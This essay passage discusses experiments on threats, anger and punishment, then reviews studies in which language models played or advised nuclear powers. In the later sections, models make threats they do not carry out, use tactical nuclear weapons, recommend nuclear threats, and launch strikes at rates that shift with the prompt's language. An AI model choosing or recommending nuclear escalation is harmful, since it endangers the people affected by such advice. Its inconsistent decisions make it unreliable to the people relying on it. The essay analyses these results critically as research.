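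On this account, a threat works partly by changing the person who makes it. Someone who has just made a threat expects to get their way, so they are more disappointed when the other person defies them. The participants' reported beliefs fit this account. Second movers who had expected the other player to share were more likely to punish a grab, even though that expectation did not affect the payoffs after the grab.

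But the experimenters controlled only who could send messages. Participants chose whether to threaten, and those who already meant to punish had more reason to threaten. The overall rate of punishment after a grab didn't rise when messages became possible, as one would expect if threats mostly revealed who was willing to punish. The same people did punish more often in rounds when they had made a threat, but they may have chosen to threaten when they already felt like punishing. A wish to be consistent could also produce this pattern without any anger.

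### Strategy or temper

A reputation motive is hard to rule out completely. Each session had at most about ten pairs and lasted 20 rounds, so people must have met some partners again. Someone who punished a partner for grabbing could hope to teach that partner to share next time. But most of the benefit would go to the other second movers, and the motive should weaken as the last round approaches.

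Dufwenberg and colleagues found that punishment after a grab became slightly more likely over the 20 rounds, after allowing for differences between people and between versions of the game. In the chain-store model, by contrast, an ordinary store fights early and gives in near the end. Participants still punished near the end, when they had the least to gain from being feared, which suggests that anger or a sense of fairness mattered more than strategy.

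Experience changed the targets' behavior more. First movers shared more often as the session went on, while the proportion of games ending in punishment stayed at about 15%. The same paper describes a public-goods experiment by Masclet, Noussair and Villeval in which threats raised contributions at first but became less effective with repetition. Experience can therefore make threats more or less effective, since people may learn that a threat is serious or that it is empty.

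Two experiments on anger had different results. Aina and colleagues found that people with high expectations punished when they responded to an actual offer, but not when they planned in advance for every possible offer. A person who cared only about outcomes would choose the same way in both cases. Persson found that people who suffered unexpected losses reported feeling worse but didn't act on it, so disappointment may lead to punishment only when there is somebody to blame.

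Rational agents might punish too, since they can also value revenge. But if the first mover knows that the second mover would punish a grab, it shares. If it knows that the second mover wouldn't, it grabs and the second mover accepts, so neither case ends in harm. Punishment occurred in the experiment partly because first movers couldn't tell whether the person they faced would punish, so anger created the same problem as any other private information. Agents who could prove how they would respond to a grab might avoid the punishment without becoming any less vengeful.

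### Three language models in a nuclear crisis

Some researchers now use language models as players. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, reports a simulation called Project Kahn in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

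Payne counted 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27%, and held steady or escalated after the other 208. Payne concludes in the abstract that threats more often provoked counter-escalation than compliance, but this count doesn't establish that, because it combines opponents that escalated with opponents that held steady. An opponent that de-escalated also didn't necessarily do what the threat demanded.

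The count also doesn't measure how often threats were carried out, only how opponents reacted to them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and, according to Payne, consistently failed to back them with matching action. In one game, it promised to respond with "appropriate measures" if its opponent used nuclear weapons, when the opponent was already using them.

Opponents backed down even less often after actual nuclear attacks than after threats. Payne reports that they backed down after 18% of attacks with tactical nuclear weapons in the main text, but 14% in an appendix, based on only 28 cases. No model chose any of the eight concession options.

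These results depend a good deal on the game's rules. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that gained enough won outright. A state that backed down after a threat therefore lost territory, and the two sides could not sign an enforceable settlement instead. Refusing to yield could be sensible in this game even if it would be disastrous in a real crisis. There is also no comparison with similar turns without threats, so it isn't clear whether the threats changed anything.

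GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne suggests that the model's training had given it a preference for restraint that the prospect of certain defeat could override. But a rational player might also escalate near the end because the opponent would have little time to retaliate.

The simulation also included accidents. Nuclear-level actions had a 5–15% chance of becoming more severe than the model had chosen, and only the side that acted knew this had happened. All-out nuclear attacks occurred three times. Gemini chose one, and accidents caused the other two after GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level of force.

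### When the same question gets a different answer

Later studies have examined related decisions without repeating Payne's tournament. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to advise states in scenarios written by experts. Each model answered every question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In crises that could escalate, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. Each scenario stops after a single choice, so the benchmark cannot show whether a model that recommended a threat would later recommend carrying it out.

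All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. Inconsistency alone doesn't prove that an agent is irrational, since the stores in the chain-store model fight at random so that rivals can't predict them. In this test, however, no opponent was observing the answers and adapting to them. The models' recommendations also depended on which country they were advising. Jensen and colleagues point out that this may be strategically appropriate, because countries differ.

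A choice that changes with the language of the question is harder to defend. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same scenario in four languages. Each model advised a nuclear-armed state on the last round of a contest with a rival that couldn't retaliate, and launching guaranteed victory. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

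When the state was already certain to win, the same model launched in 40% of English runs and never in Japanese. This difference is weaker evidence of inconsistency than the one in the even contest, because an agent that cares only about winning has no reason to prefer either choice when victory is certain. In the even contest, launching improved the chance of victory, so an agent with fixed aims should have made the same choice in both languages. An agent that refused to launch in Japanese on moral grounds should also have refused in English.

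Telling the model to do all its thinking in English raised the launch rate in the one-sided contest from 40% to 93%. When the model was given the same English scenario but told to think in Japanese, the rate was 37%. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons associates them more strongly with their victims, and that models learn this association from their training text. If so, the models' decisions partly reflect how people write about war, which makes them a poor guide to what ideally rational agents would do.
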